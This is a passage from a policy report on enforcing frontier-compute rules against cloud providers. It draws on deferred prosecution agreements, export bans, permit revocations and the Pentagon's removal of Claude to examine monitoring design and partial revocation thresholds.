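The reports stay secret unless the prosecutors decide that publishing them would help their work, the law requires it, or the bank and the monitor agree to it. The reason given in the agreement is that publicity could reveal business secrets and discourage cooperation. That is sensible enough, but the secrecy means outsiders can rarely tell whether a monitor has achieved anything.

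### HSBC and Standard Chartered

HSBC's agreement of December 2012 lasted five years and required a monitor. In 2015 prosecutors told the court that the monitor thought the bank was improving too slowly. They did not declare a breach, and when the agreement ended on schedule in December 2017, they had the charges dismissed. HSBC may have earned the dismissal by then, but outsiders cannot check because the monitor's reports are not public.

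Standard Chartered signed a two-year agreement in the same month as HSBC. In 2014 prosecutors extended it by three years, and several shorter extensions followed. In 2019 they added another two years, and the bank agreed to pay American and British authorities about $1.1 billion, largely over further sanctions violations. The agreement ended in 2021, more than eight years after it began.

Extending a deferred prosecution agreement is a useful penalty because it keeps the bank at risk of prosecution without harming its customers. By the third or fourth extension, though, managers may reasonably conclude that the worst likely consequence is another one. The extensions don't prove that Standard Chartered ignored its promises, since many of the violations in the 2019 settlement happened before the first agreement.

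### Boeing breaks its agreement

In Boeing's case, prosecutors did declare a breach. In January 2021, they had charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about flight-control software on the 737 Max. Two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay a fine of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families, according to FlightGlobal, but did not have to accept a monitor.

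Two days before the agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. In May the Department of Justice found that Boeing had failed to set up and enforce a proper anti-fraud programme, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. If the panel had held for a few more months, prosecutors might well have let the agreement expire without objection.

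In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor had the power to reject the plea, and did so in December over the terms for the monitor. In May 2025, the parties reached a non-prosecution agreement instead, which left him much less to decide.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Consultant hired by Boeing |
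| New fine | $243.6m | $243.6m | $243.6m |

The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which lasts two years, also required Boeing to pay $444.5 million to the families and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Spending since July 2024, ten months before the deal, counts toward the $455 million. When the same sum appeared in the rejected plea, the department described it as about 75% more a year than Boeing had planned to spend on compliance, which would mean that only about $195 million of it was additional.

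O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge in November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog where the families' lawyer Paul Cassell writes about the case, quotes the judge's summary of the government's position, which was that Boeing had failed to reform on its own and needed a monitor, but would now fix its culture with "a consultant of its own choosing". O'Connor agreed with the families that the deal did not secure enough accountability, but he could not block it for that reason.

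Prosecutors gave some good reasons for the deal. Boeing had improved its compliance programme since the breach, and the FAA was watching it more closely. They also argued that a jury might acquit the company, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). That fear was realistic, because in 2022 a jury had acquitted a former Boeing pilot charged over the same deception. But a company's admissions are supposed to make it easy to convict after a breach. If prosecutors still fear a trial, the threat of prosecution behind these agreements is weaker than it looks.

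The families also lost on appeal. In 2023 the appeals court ruled that it was too early to challenge the 2021 agreement. In March 2026 it held that the challenge no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, and that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal. Cassell complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the families will now probably never get a remedy. Boeing's lawyer, however, said that more than 60 other families actively supported the deal.

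Sack (2025) concludes in *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close* that prosecutors keep enormous discretion and courts can do very little about it, though victims have more influence than they used to. Breaching its deferred prosecution agreement cost Boeing about $690 million in new fines and compensation, in addition to the extra compliance spending. But Boeing avoided a conviction and ended up with lighter supervision than it had accepted in 2024.

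### What TD is paying for its repairs

TD's agreement is tougher. The monitor's three-year term started after the plea of October 2024, so it will run until at least October 2027. The agreement lasts at least two years longer, and prosecutors can extend the monitor's term until the agreement ends. If TD sells a large part of the business, the buyer must take on the same duties. The Canadian parent is also responsible for compliance, and the U.S. Department of Justice told Senator Warren that prosecutors can charge it if anyone violates the agreement. A cloud authority would want a similar clause for parent companies, because its order might otherwise bind only a local subsidiary.

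TD spent $561 million improving its American money-laundering controls in 2026 and expects to spend another $350 million to $400 million in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Managers hope to finish their part of the work in 2027, and the bank will then have to show that the changes last.

Some of this money presumably pays for work TD should have done years earlier, so the amount gives a better idea of what the bank saved than the $723,098 profit figure in the plea agreement.

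A closed bank could not have made these repairs, and its customers would have had to switch banks. TD's American chief says the programme is much stronger than it was a year ago, but that is the bank's own assessment, and the monitor's assessment is secret.

### Whether companies offend again

In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. That figure is hard to interpret, because a bank with hundreds of subsidiaries has many more chances to offend than a small manufacturer.

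The dates can also mislead. HSBC signed two more deferred prosecution agreements, over currency trading and secret Swiss accounts, soon after its first one ended. But the offences in both had taken place by 2011, before HSBC had promised to reform. Stericycle, a medical-waste company, signed an agreement over foreign bribery in 2022. Common Dreams (2026), citing figures from the Wall Street Journal, lists it among at least six companies that had reached such agreements so far in 2026.

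To find out whether deferred prosecution agreements work, a researcher would have to compare companies that signed them with similar ones that were convicted. No convincing study of this kind seems to exist. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no way of measuring whether its agreements helped to reduce corporate crime.

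The evidence about individuals is better. In *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (2021), the economists Michael Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel studied first-time felony defendants in Harris County, Texas. Sudden changes in local practice gave similar defendants very different chances of avoiding a conviction. Those who avoided one reoffended about half as often over the next ten years and were more likely to have jobs. But a criminal record makes it harder for a person to find legal work, which isn't a problem for a company like HSBC, so the result is probably weak evidence about large companies.

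### Fewer monitors since 2025

In May 2025 the Justice Department decided that monitors should be rare. Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, told prosecutors to impose one only if the company could not be expected to reform without it. He also said that agreements should almost never last longer than three years, and told prosecutors to look for existing agreements that could end early. His rules on selecting monitors also capped their hourly rates and required prosecutors to approve their budgets.

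A March 2026 policy extended this approach to nearly the whole department. Companies that report their own offences and cooperate fully will not get a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A company that cooperates but narrowly misses the standard for self-reporting can still receive a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, with no monitor and a smaller fine, according to Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement* (2026). In October the department's Fraud Division promised aggressive enforcement against companies that do not come forward, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026).

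Some companies have already benefited. Law360's *Compliance Group Of The Year* reports that the commodities group Glencore won an early end to its monitorship. In August 2026, prosecutors asked a judge to release Freepoint, another commodities firm, from its agreement nearly four months early (Steele, 2026, *Feds Seek Early End To Commodities Firm Bribery Case DPA*).

But monitors were already becoming less common before the policy changed. The department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024 and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One*, though Tonolli counts none in 2025. TD's monitor isn't in the Fraud Section's figures because a different section imposed it.

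The total number of settlements has also fallen. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 in 2025, including cases where the department decided not to prosecute, down from 104 the year before. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* uses a narrower count and lists 34 for 2025, of which only three were deferred prosecution agreements and 21 were guilty pleas.

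A cloud provider might still get a monitor under these rules, which direct prosecutors to consider threats to national security and whether a regulator already supervises the company well enough. Nobody currently supervises frontier-scale computing in this way. A separate permit authority would not have to follow the department's criminal policy anyway. Owen (2026) makes a similar point about civil competition cases in *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*, though he works for a company that sells monitoring.

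### When breaking the promise is cheaper

Critics of deferred prosecution agreements think they turn punishment into a business expense. Defenders reply that an agreement makes a company fix its problems, while closing the company only punishes people who did nothing wrong. Both are right some of the time, depending on what happens to a company that breaks the agreement.

Suppose reform would cost a provider R. If it doesn't reform, the authority notices with probability q and then acts on the breach with probability b, which costs the provider P. It saves money by keeping its promise only if:

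qbP > R

If reform costs a provider $500 million, the penalty for failing to reform is $2 billion, and the authority has a 50% chance of noticing a failure, then the provider has a financial reason to reform only if the authority is more than 50% likely to impose the penalty once it notices. A monitor helps by making the authority more likely to notice, but even a monitor who notices everything makes no difference if the authority always responds to a breach with another extension.

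If the provider breaches the agreement, deciding whether to revoke its permit is often as hard as it was the first time. The hospitals that made the authority reluctant to revoke the permit still use the provider's servers, and the authority now also has to admit that its own deal failed. A threat to close the whole provider is no more believable after being postponed for three years, so it would help if the agreement specified a breach penalty that the authority would be willing to impose.

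### A monitor inside a cloud provider

A cloud monitor would need to check whether the provider knows its large customers, can account for its chips and refuses unlicensed work in practice.

For every customer above the licensing threshold, the monitor could check the provider's identity file against company registries and the customer's licence against the licensing authority's records. For smaller customers, the monitor would look for accounts that share an address, a bank card or an administrator, since a developer might have split one large job among them.

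The monitor can't read every small customer's file, but a random sample will reveal common faults. If 5% of the files are faulty, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling is a poor way to find a single hidden customer. If one customer in 10,000 is secretly training a frontier model, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The monitor should therefore examine every large cluster and sample only the rest.

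The allocation records show who used which chips, and when. The monitor could add up the chip-hours in these records, including idle time and repairs, and compare the total with the chip-hours available from all the chips in the building. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the records cover only 130 million, 86 million are missing. That gap would be large enough to hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs about 82 million chip-hours at the chip speed and 34% efficiency in Heim and colleagues' example. The count has to include the provider's own AI teams and any developer in which it owns shares, because it has the most reason to protect these customers.

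Refusals are harder to judge, because a provider that never refuses anyone may have honest customers or careless staff. The monitor would want a list of every customer who reached a warning level, showing what the staff did next and who overruled them if they wanted to stop the work. It would also want to check whether the person who overruled them earned a bonus from the sale. TD had to stop paying bonuses to employees who fell short on compliance, and a provider could do the same. The monitor might also set up a shell company and apply for a large cluster without a licence to see how the provider responds.

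TD's timetable would be far too slow for monitoring a cloud provider. The first report can arrive 270 days after the monitor starts, by which time a developer could have completed three 90-day training runs. A dispute over a recommendation can last 105 days before it reaches the prosecutors. A cloud monitor would need to see large allocations as they happen and report a suspicious one to the authority the same day. The provider should also have to pause the disputed job until the authority decides.

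Providers and their customers will worry about trade secrets, since a rival could learn a great deal from the size and timing of a training run. But the monitor can do most of this work without seeing any model or training code. Identity files, billing records and chip counts are usually enough, and the monitor can read them on the provider's premises without taking copies. The monitor's staff should be barred from working for a competing provider or AI developer for a few years afterwards, though this might make it hard to find people who understand the machines.

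The full reports could stay confidential, as TD's do, but the authority could publish a page of figures each year, such as how many large clusters the monitor checked, how many files failed and how many recommendations were overdue. These figures would reveal very little to a rival, and publishing them would make it harder for the authority to extend a failing agreement without explaining why.

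## Withdrawals that governments carried out, and how long they lasted

Governments sometimes cut off a firm that many others rely on. The cases below show how much notice authorities give and whether they stick to their decisions, though none of the firms was a hyperscale cloud provider.

The six cases are all well known and American. Each was chosen to show something different, so they can't be used to estimate how often withdrawals last. They leave out revocations that nobody wrote about and cases in which officials considered a withdrawal but decided against it.

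### ZTE loses its American suppliers for 89 days

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telephone network equipment, admitted 380 violations of American export rules over sales to Iran and North Korea, and agreed to civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion. Its settlement with BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, also included a seven-year ban on dealing in American goods and technology. BIS suspended the ban and $300 million of the penalties for as long as ZTE complied with the settlement.

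ZTE's breach was quite small. It had told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. After BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had never sent the letters of reprimand and that all but one of the employees had received their bonuses, according to the bureau's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018).

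BIS gave notice on 13 March that it might activate the ban. ZTE replied three days later that it would make no sense to risk a penalty that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid writing some letters and cutting some bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had behaved illogically all along, and had lied even when it knew it was under investigation. BIS also reasoned that another $300 million probably wouldn't make ZTE truthful, since the $892 million it had already paid had not. On 15 April, BIS activated the full ban, effective immediately.

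The threat of a ban did not stop ZTE from paying the bonuses, and anyone who relies on very severe threats has reason to ask why. Its managers may not have believed that BIS would go through with the ban, or the people who decided on bonuses may never have thought about it.

The ban stopped companies from selling American parts to ZTE and from servicing the American equipment it already had. American firms supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and its phones ran on Google's Android. On 9 May ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Caixin Global, *ZTE Halts Main Business Operations Following U.S. Ban*, 2018). It had about 80,000 employees.

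Four days later President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many people in China were losing their jobs (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The United States and China were in the middle of trade talks. Trump was also weeks away from meeting North Korea's leader and could use China's help (Fortune, *Trump Says He's Working With Xi Jinping*, 2018).

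BIS signed a new settlement on 8 June. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow (held by a bank in case of another violation) and replace its whole board and senior management. It also had to accept a compliance team that BIS would choose and that would report to BIS for ten years. The Senate voted that month to restore the ban, but the final defence bill did not include that measure.

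ZTE's customers had to wait for technical support after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its ban on the company on 15 April 2018. On 2 July, after 78 days, BIS let companies resume some support for a month, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban altogether on 13 July, after 89 days.

This was arguably a success for BIS, which in three months obtained another $1 billion, a new board at the company and a compliance team inside it that BIS chose. The first settlement had also brought in a lot of money, but no such team. The case showed more clearly than any other here that an American agency would carry out a threat that could ruin a very large firm. But it also showed the next company to receive such a threat that its country's president could appeal to Washington.

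A provider that expects an early reversal has much less to lose. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss from revocation had to reach $3 billion. A permanent full revocation would cost the provider $500 billion, so a 0.6% chance of it was enough. If the provider instead expects to get its permit back within three months and lose $20 billion, a little more than AWS's quarterly operating profit, the necessary chance is 3/20, or 15%. The real chance needed would be lower because some customers who left during the ban would never come back, but it would still be many times 0.6%.

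### A ban held in reserve

BIS used what it calls a suspended denial order on ZTE. The agency imposes the ban as part of a settlement, and the company agrees to it in advance. If the company later breaks a condition, BIS sends a notice, reads the reply and decides whether to activate the ban. It does not have to prove the original violation again or persuade a jury.

A suspended export denial order can be enforced faster than a deferred prosecution agreement. ZTE lost its US suppliers 33 days after the Bureau of Industry and Security gave notice. In Boeing's case, the Justice Department found a breach of the agreement in May 2024 and was still negotiating its response a year later.

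BIS has since used a suspended ban against Seagate, a hard-drive maker with its American headquarters in California. Seagate kept selling to the Chinese company Huawei after new export rules had led its only two competitors to stop. Between August 2020 and September 2021, it sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without the necessary licences. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, ordered audits and imposed a five-year suspended ban, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

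The agency said the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales, so Seagate's gain, G in the earlier formula, was less than $150 million. If there is no other penalty, a fine of that size deters a company that thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being caught.

Seagate gained more because its competitors obeyed the rules and stopped selling drives to Huawei. That left Huawei with no other supplier, and it named Seagate a "key strategic supplier". Cloud providers would face the same temptation to keep selling. If two of the three largest refused to serve an unlicensed developer, the third could charge that developer almost anything for its chips.

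In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar settlement with Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines. The company had illegally shipped equipment to China and agreed to pay about $252 million, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. The settlement also includes two internal audits and a three-year suspended ban.

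BIS seems unlikely to activate either ban in full. Seagate is one of only three companies that make hard drives, which cloud data centres use in enormous numbers. Applied Materials supplies chip factories that American companies depend on. A suspended ban shortens the procedure, but the authority must still be willing to activate it.

BIS had a milder choice with ZTE, because the 2017 order allowed a ban of up to seven years. It could have activated a six-month ban, or perhaps exempted repairs to existing networks. ZTE would still have suffered badly that year, but it might have needed less help from Trump. A cloud authority could write several such steps into a suspended order, so that it didn't have to choose between the full penalty and none on the day of the breach.

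### Huawei and the rural networks

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei, a much larger Chinese maker of network equipment and phones, on its Entity List, so anyone sending it American goods, software or technology needed a licence. BIS acted this time because a committee of several departments had found reasonable cause to believe that Huawei was involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, not because the company had broken a settlement.

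Huawei got no notice, but within days, on 20 May, BIS issued a temporary general licence to help Huawei's customers. This was a wind-down licence in the sense used here, and for 90 days it let companies keep supporting networks and phones already in use. Small American telephone companies had bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and without updates and spare parts some rural areas might have lost service.

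Ninety days proved too short, so BIS extended the licence five times. It expired in August 2020, almost 15 months after the listing. In the same month, BIS closed a large gap in its controls by extending them to many chips made abroad with American technology. This is the rule that Seagate broke.

The rural companies still had Huawei and ZTE equipment. In 2020 Congress decided to help smaller carriers remove and replace it, and provided $1.9 billion. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, put the eligible cost at about $4.98 billion. Congress did not provide the remaining $3 billion or so until December 2024.

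That is a lot of money to replace a supplier that had only a small share of the American market. It is a poor basis for estimating the cost of replacing AWS, since swapping antennas on remote towers is different from moving a hospital's records. But the government took more than five years after the listing to fund the replacement in full, even though both parties in Congress wanted Huawei gone.

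Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, after it had lost access to the best chips and sold one of its phone brands. By 2024, revenue was close to its earlier peak, and Huawei was selling phones with advanced chips made in China. The listing still appears to be in force, though BIS has granted licences for some sales.

### China Telecom loses an actual permit

The closest case to revoking an operating permit is that of China Telecom Americas, which belongs to a Chinese state-owned group. For almost twenty years, it held the section 214 authorizations that the Communications Act requires of companies carrying telephone calls and other telecoms traffic in the United States.

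In April 2020 several federal departments recommended that the FCC withdraw the authorizations, and the FCC asked the company to explain why it should keep them. The FCC opened formal proceedings in December and revoked the authorizations in October 2021, on the grounds that the Chinese government could make the company intercept or misroute American communications.

The company then had 60 days to stop the services. Its customers included Chinese students and travellers who used its mobile service, and the FCC promised them a guide in English and Chinese to other options. A federal court refused the company's request to pause the order, and in December 2022 it upheld the revocation.

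Very little seems to have gone wrong for the customers. They had plenty of other telephone companies to choose from, and anyone who followed the news had known for 18 months that the service might end.

The company could go on offering data centres and cloud services, because American law required no such permit for them. The revocation was therefore accidentally partial, and a cloud authority could easily make the same mistake if it wrote a permit law that covered only today's products.

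### Chip plants that got a licence every year instead

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips at factories in China that need American machines and spare parts. When the United States restricted exports of such equipment in October 2022, it gave the two companies temporary permission to keep buying it. A year later, BIS made the permission open-ended under its "validated end-user" scheme for trusted buyers.

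At the end of August 2025, BIS announced that it would take that status away on 31 December, after 120 days' notice. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or move to better technology. Just before the deadline, the companies reportedly received licences covering all of 2026.

Production did not stop, so it is debatable whether this was a withdrawal. But the companies lost a permission that had no end date and received one that BIS could refuse to renew each winter. A company in that position has a strong reason to behave well every year. A cloud authority may therefore find a permit that expires easier to use than one that lasts until it is revoked. Refusing to renew a permit would hurt customers as much as revoking it, but everyone would know the date in advance.

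South Korea was negotiating a large trade and investment deal with Washington that autumn, and nobody wanted a sudden shortage of memory chips. Either could explain why the withdrawal caused so little disruption. But BIS had promised from the start to license existing production, so pressure from Seoul can't be the whole explanation.

### Arthur Andersen could not come back

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm convicted over Enron, agreed to stop auditing public companies by 31 August 2002, eleven weeks after the verdict.

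The firm's clients had more warning than that, because the indictment had become public in March. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, had arranged for companies that could not get a signed audit from Andersen in time to file unaudited accounts and supply audited ones within 60 days. Andersen's clients, about 2,300 of them public companies, found new auditors, mostly at the four other large firms, and many of its staff moved to the same four.

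Accounts of Andersen usually omit that the third parties who suffered most were probably its employees and partners, and that its clients coped fairly well.

Andersen won its appeal in 2005, too late to save the firm, because an audit firm consists of its people and they had left. ZTE could recover when BIS restored its access to suppliers after 89 days, because it still had its factories and engineers. A cloud provider would fall between the two. After a year's revocation it would still have its buildings and chips, but many of its customers would have spent heavily on leaving and would not want to pay for another move.

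The closure also made it harder to penalize the four large audit firms that remained, because prosecutors had more reason to worry about losing another. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade taxes, it received a deferred prosecution agreement.

### The Pentagon removes a product it was using

In the five earlier cases, the authority made little use of the provider's services. But the Defense Department was using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, when it decided to remove it.

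Claude was built into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts used Claude with other models to review satellite images and drone footage, help identify possible targets and write one-page reports, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish report based on the BBC's.

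In September 2025 the department insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic said in a court filing that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 4 March he sent the company two notices designating it a "supply chain risk".

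The notices relied on two procurement laws, neither of which lets the government close a company or stop it from selling to the public. The designation still in force allows the department to remove Claude from its own systems and forbid its contractors to use it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the rest of the federal government can still buy Anthropic's products. The designation was separate from the June export-control order on two Anthropic models.

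Hegseth set his deadline the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The department kept using Claude during the war, reportedly to support the operations, and missed the deadline at the end of August. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete for classified work. Some staff were apparently still using Claude around the end of September. In October, the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Claude (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

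The Pentagon took about seven months to withdraw one AI model, even though it had every incentive to show that it could manage without it. In the meantime, it signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst who used to work at the Pentagon, told the BBC that such systems can be hard to remove once they are integrated. A small hospital may need much longer than seven months to replace the cloud provider that all its systems run on.

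The litigation is unfinished. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation" against Anthropic for its public statements.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. It was enough that Anthropic, which trains Claude and could update it, could in theory change how the model behaves. The majority also excused the lack of proper notice because the matter was urgent. The department's continued use of Claude did not change the majority's view, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation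 Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

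The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, after the ruling, a cloud provider that threatened to cut off the government over unpaid bills would count as a supply chain risk, since it too can "manipulate" a service. If so, the Defense Department already has a severe penalty for its own cloud suppliers. A provider would lose its defence contracts, but the penalty would not stop a training run for a private customer.

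### Why some withdrawals lasted

| Case | Notice before it took effect | What happened to it | Foreign-owned? | Could customers switch? | Did governments bargain over it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | 11 weeks after the verdict | Permanent, despite a successful appeal | No | Yes, quickly | No |
| ZTE, 2018 | 33 days for ZTE, none for its customers | Lifted after 89 days | Yes | Only slowly | Yes |
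| Huawei, 2019 | None, but existing users got almost 15 months | Apparently still in force | Yes | Yes, at great cost | Yes |
| China Telecom Americas, 2021 | 60 days, after 18 months of proceedings | Upheld in court | Yes | Yes, easily | Apparently not |
| Samsung and SK Hynix plants, 2025 | 120 days | Yearly licences replaced the standing permission | Yes | Not quickly | Probably |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Six months to stop using it | One designation struck down, one in force | No | Yes, in about seven months | No |

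Foreign ownership only partly explains how long withdrawals lasted. It surely makes a withdrawal easier to start, because the workers who lose their jobs vote in another country. But ZTE was as foreign as Huawei, and its ban lasted only 89 days, while Andersen, an American firm, never returned. A foreign company's government may also have something that Washington wants.

The availability of substitutes fits the cases better. China Telecom's customers and Andersen's clients had other suppliers ready, and those withdrawals lasted. ZTE's customers and the buyers of Korean memory chips had none, and the government gave way or stopped short. The Huawei withdrawal lasted even though rural carriers were stuck with its equipment, but the government exempted those carriers and later paid for new equipment. In effect it bought the substitutes, and the Pentagon did much the same when it signed contracts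 with Anthropic's rivals.

The effect of a withdrawal also depends on whether the company or its customers need the substitute. ZTE stopped operating because it could not replace American parts, whatever its customers did. Huawei could not replace them at first either, but it had more money and several years, and eventually replaced them in part. A cloud provider that lost only its access to new chips would be closer to Huawei's position.

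Bargaining between governments best explains what happened to ZTE, because Trump said publicly that he was working with Xi to save it. Such bargaining doesn't always work. Trump met Xi in June 2019 and announced that American companies could sell to Huawei again. BIS granted some licences, but Huawei stayed on the Entity List.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. In both withdrawals that the government reversed or softened, the substitutes were poor and a foreign government was also negotiating, so either factor might have been enough. The difference matters for an American authority that wants to punish Amazon or Microsoft. It would not have to placate a foreign government, which should help, but the customers would be domestic and would have very few alternatives.

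The purpose of the withdrawal may matter as much as any of the three. BIS cut off ZTE because it had lied, and once ZTE had a new board and inspectors, BIS could say that the penalty had worked. The government acted against Huawei and China Telecom because it thought their presence was the danger, and no fine or new board would have changed who controlled them. A provider that had hosted an unlicensed training run could fall into either group. If the authority blamed careless managers, replacing them would give it an easy reason to restore the permit. If the provider owned a large part of the developer, it would have the same reason to host another unlicensed run even under new managers.

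## Partial revocation limited to frontier-scale services

A provider that lost only its permit for frontier-scale services could keep hosting hospital records and payrolls. But the authority would have to define those services in a way that the provider could apply to its own machines and an inspector could verify. A careless definition might leave the dangerous training running, or cut off customers who have nothing to do with it.

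### Six ways to draw the line

The authority could limit the size of training runs or clusters, or it could base the restriction on the chips used, the customers or the dates of their contracts. It could also let all services continue at their present size but forbid growth.

| Line | What the authority measures | What stops | What continues | How a provider could stay under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
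| Training computation | Operations in each training run | Runs above the limit | Smaller runs, inference, ordinary hosting | Splitting a run between accounts or stages |
| Cluster size | Peak speed of the chips that one customer can link together | Rental of large clusters | Small clusters, ordinary hosting | Renting out slightly smaller clusters for longer |
| Chip type | Which chips the provider has installed | All work on the listed chips | Work on general-purpose processors | Using more of a slightly weaker chip |
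| Customer class | Who the customer and its owners are | Sales to frontier developers | Sales to everyone else | Selling through resellers or shell companies |
| New contracts only | Dates and sizes of contracts | New and larger rentals | Existing contracts | Signing long contracts early |
| Expansion only | Total accelerator capacity | Growth | Everything already running | Renting capacity through another company |

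A limit on training computation tracks the danger most closely, because the most capable models generally need the most computation. But a run crosses the limit only near its end, when the developer has already done most of the training. A developer can also split a run between providers, so Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computation as well as the total.

The authority can work out a limit on the rate, and so on the size of a cluster, from the limit on the total:

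peak speed allowed = total operations ÷ (share of the peak achieved × seconds)

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, at 34% of peak performance, needs hardware with a peak of about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or roughly 38,000 H100s. The revoked executive order of 2023 made companies report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. That threshold would be too high for a ban, because a cluster just below it could finish the same run in 34 days. Even under a 38,000-chip limit, a developer could use 19,000 chips for six months, so the authority would also have to track each developer's total computation over time.

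An inspector can examine the network to decide which chips belong to one cluster. Heim and colleagues note that the cable layout shows whether two machines could work on the same job, and that traffic in and out of the building can reveal machines elsewhere that are working on that job. This evidence will become less reliable if developers get better at training across distant sites.

Chip type is the easiest criterion to inspect, but a hospital's note-summarising tool may run on the same accelerators as a frontier model. Manufacturers can also design around a list of restricted chips. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its best chips with connections slow enough to fall just outside the rules.

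A partial revocation that barred a provider from serving frontier AI developers would cut off their payroll and email systems along with their training. It would also not apply to the provider's own AI team unless the rule covered internal use, which Heim and colleagues recommend.

The last two lines, on new contracts and on expansion, protect existing customers best, but the offending developer is usually one of them. These limits are therefore more useful as a first step, or as a milder penalty for a provider whose violation has already ended.

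The best combination is probably a limit on cluster size, backed by a limit on total computation. The authority would have to apply both limits across all of a customer's linked accounts and to the provider's own teams. It would also need to allow inference on large clusters without letting a provider pass off reinforcement learning as inference. Network traffic should help distinguish the two, because a model that serves the public sends its answers out over the internet, while most of the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning stay inside the data centre.

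### Separate clusters and shared systems

A dedicated training cluster is fairly easy to separate from the rest of a cloud. It often fills its own hall or building, and one customer reserves it for months at a time. The provider can cut off that customer's access without affecting neighboring servers.

Other systems serve every customer. The hospital and the AI developer may log in through the same identity service, which checks who they are and what they are allowed to do. Their data can travel over the same network links, and the same billing system charges them both. An order to stop every service that supports frontier training would cover these systems too, and would lock out the hospital along with the developer. The AWS outage of October 2025 showed how far a problem in one shared service can spread.

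The order should therefore list clusters and accounts, and leave shared systems alone. The provider would remove the developer's permissions from the identity service, stop the developer's jobs and send a final bill, while the same systems kept working for the hospital.

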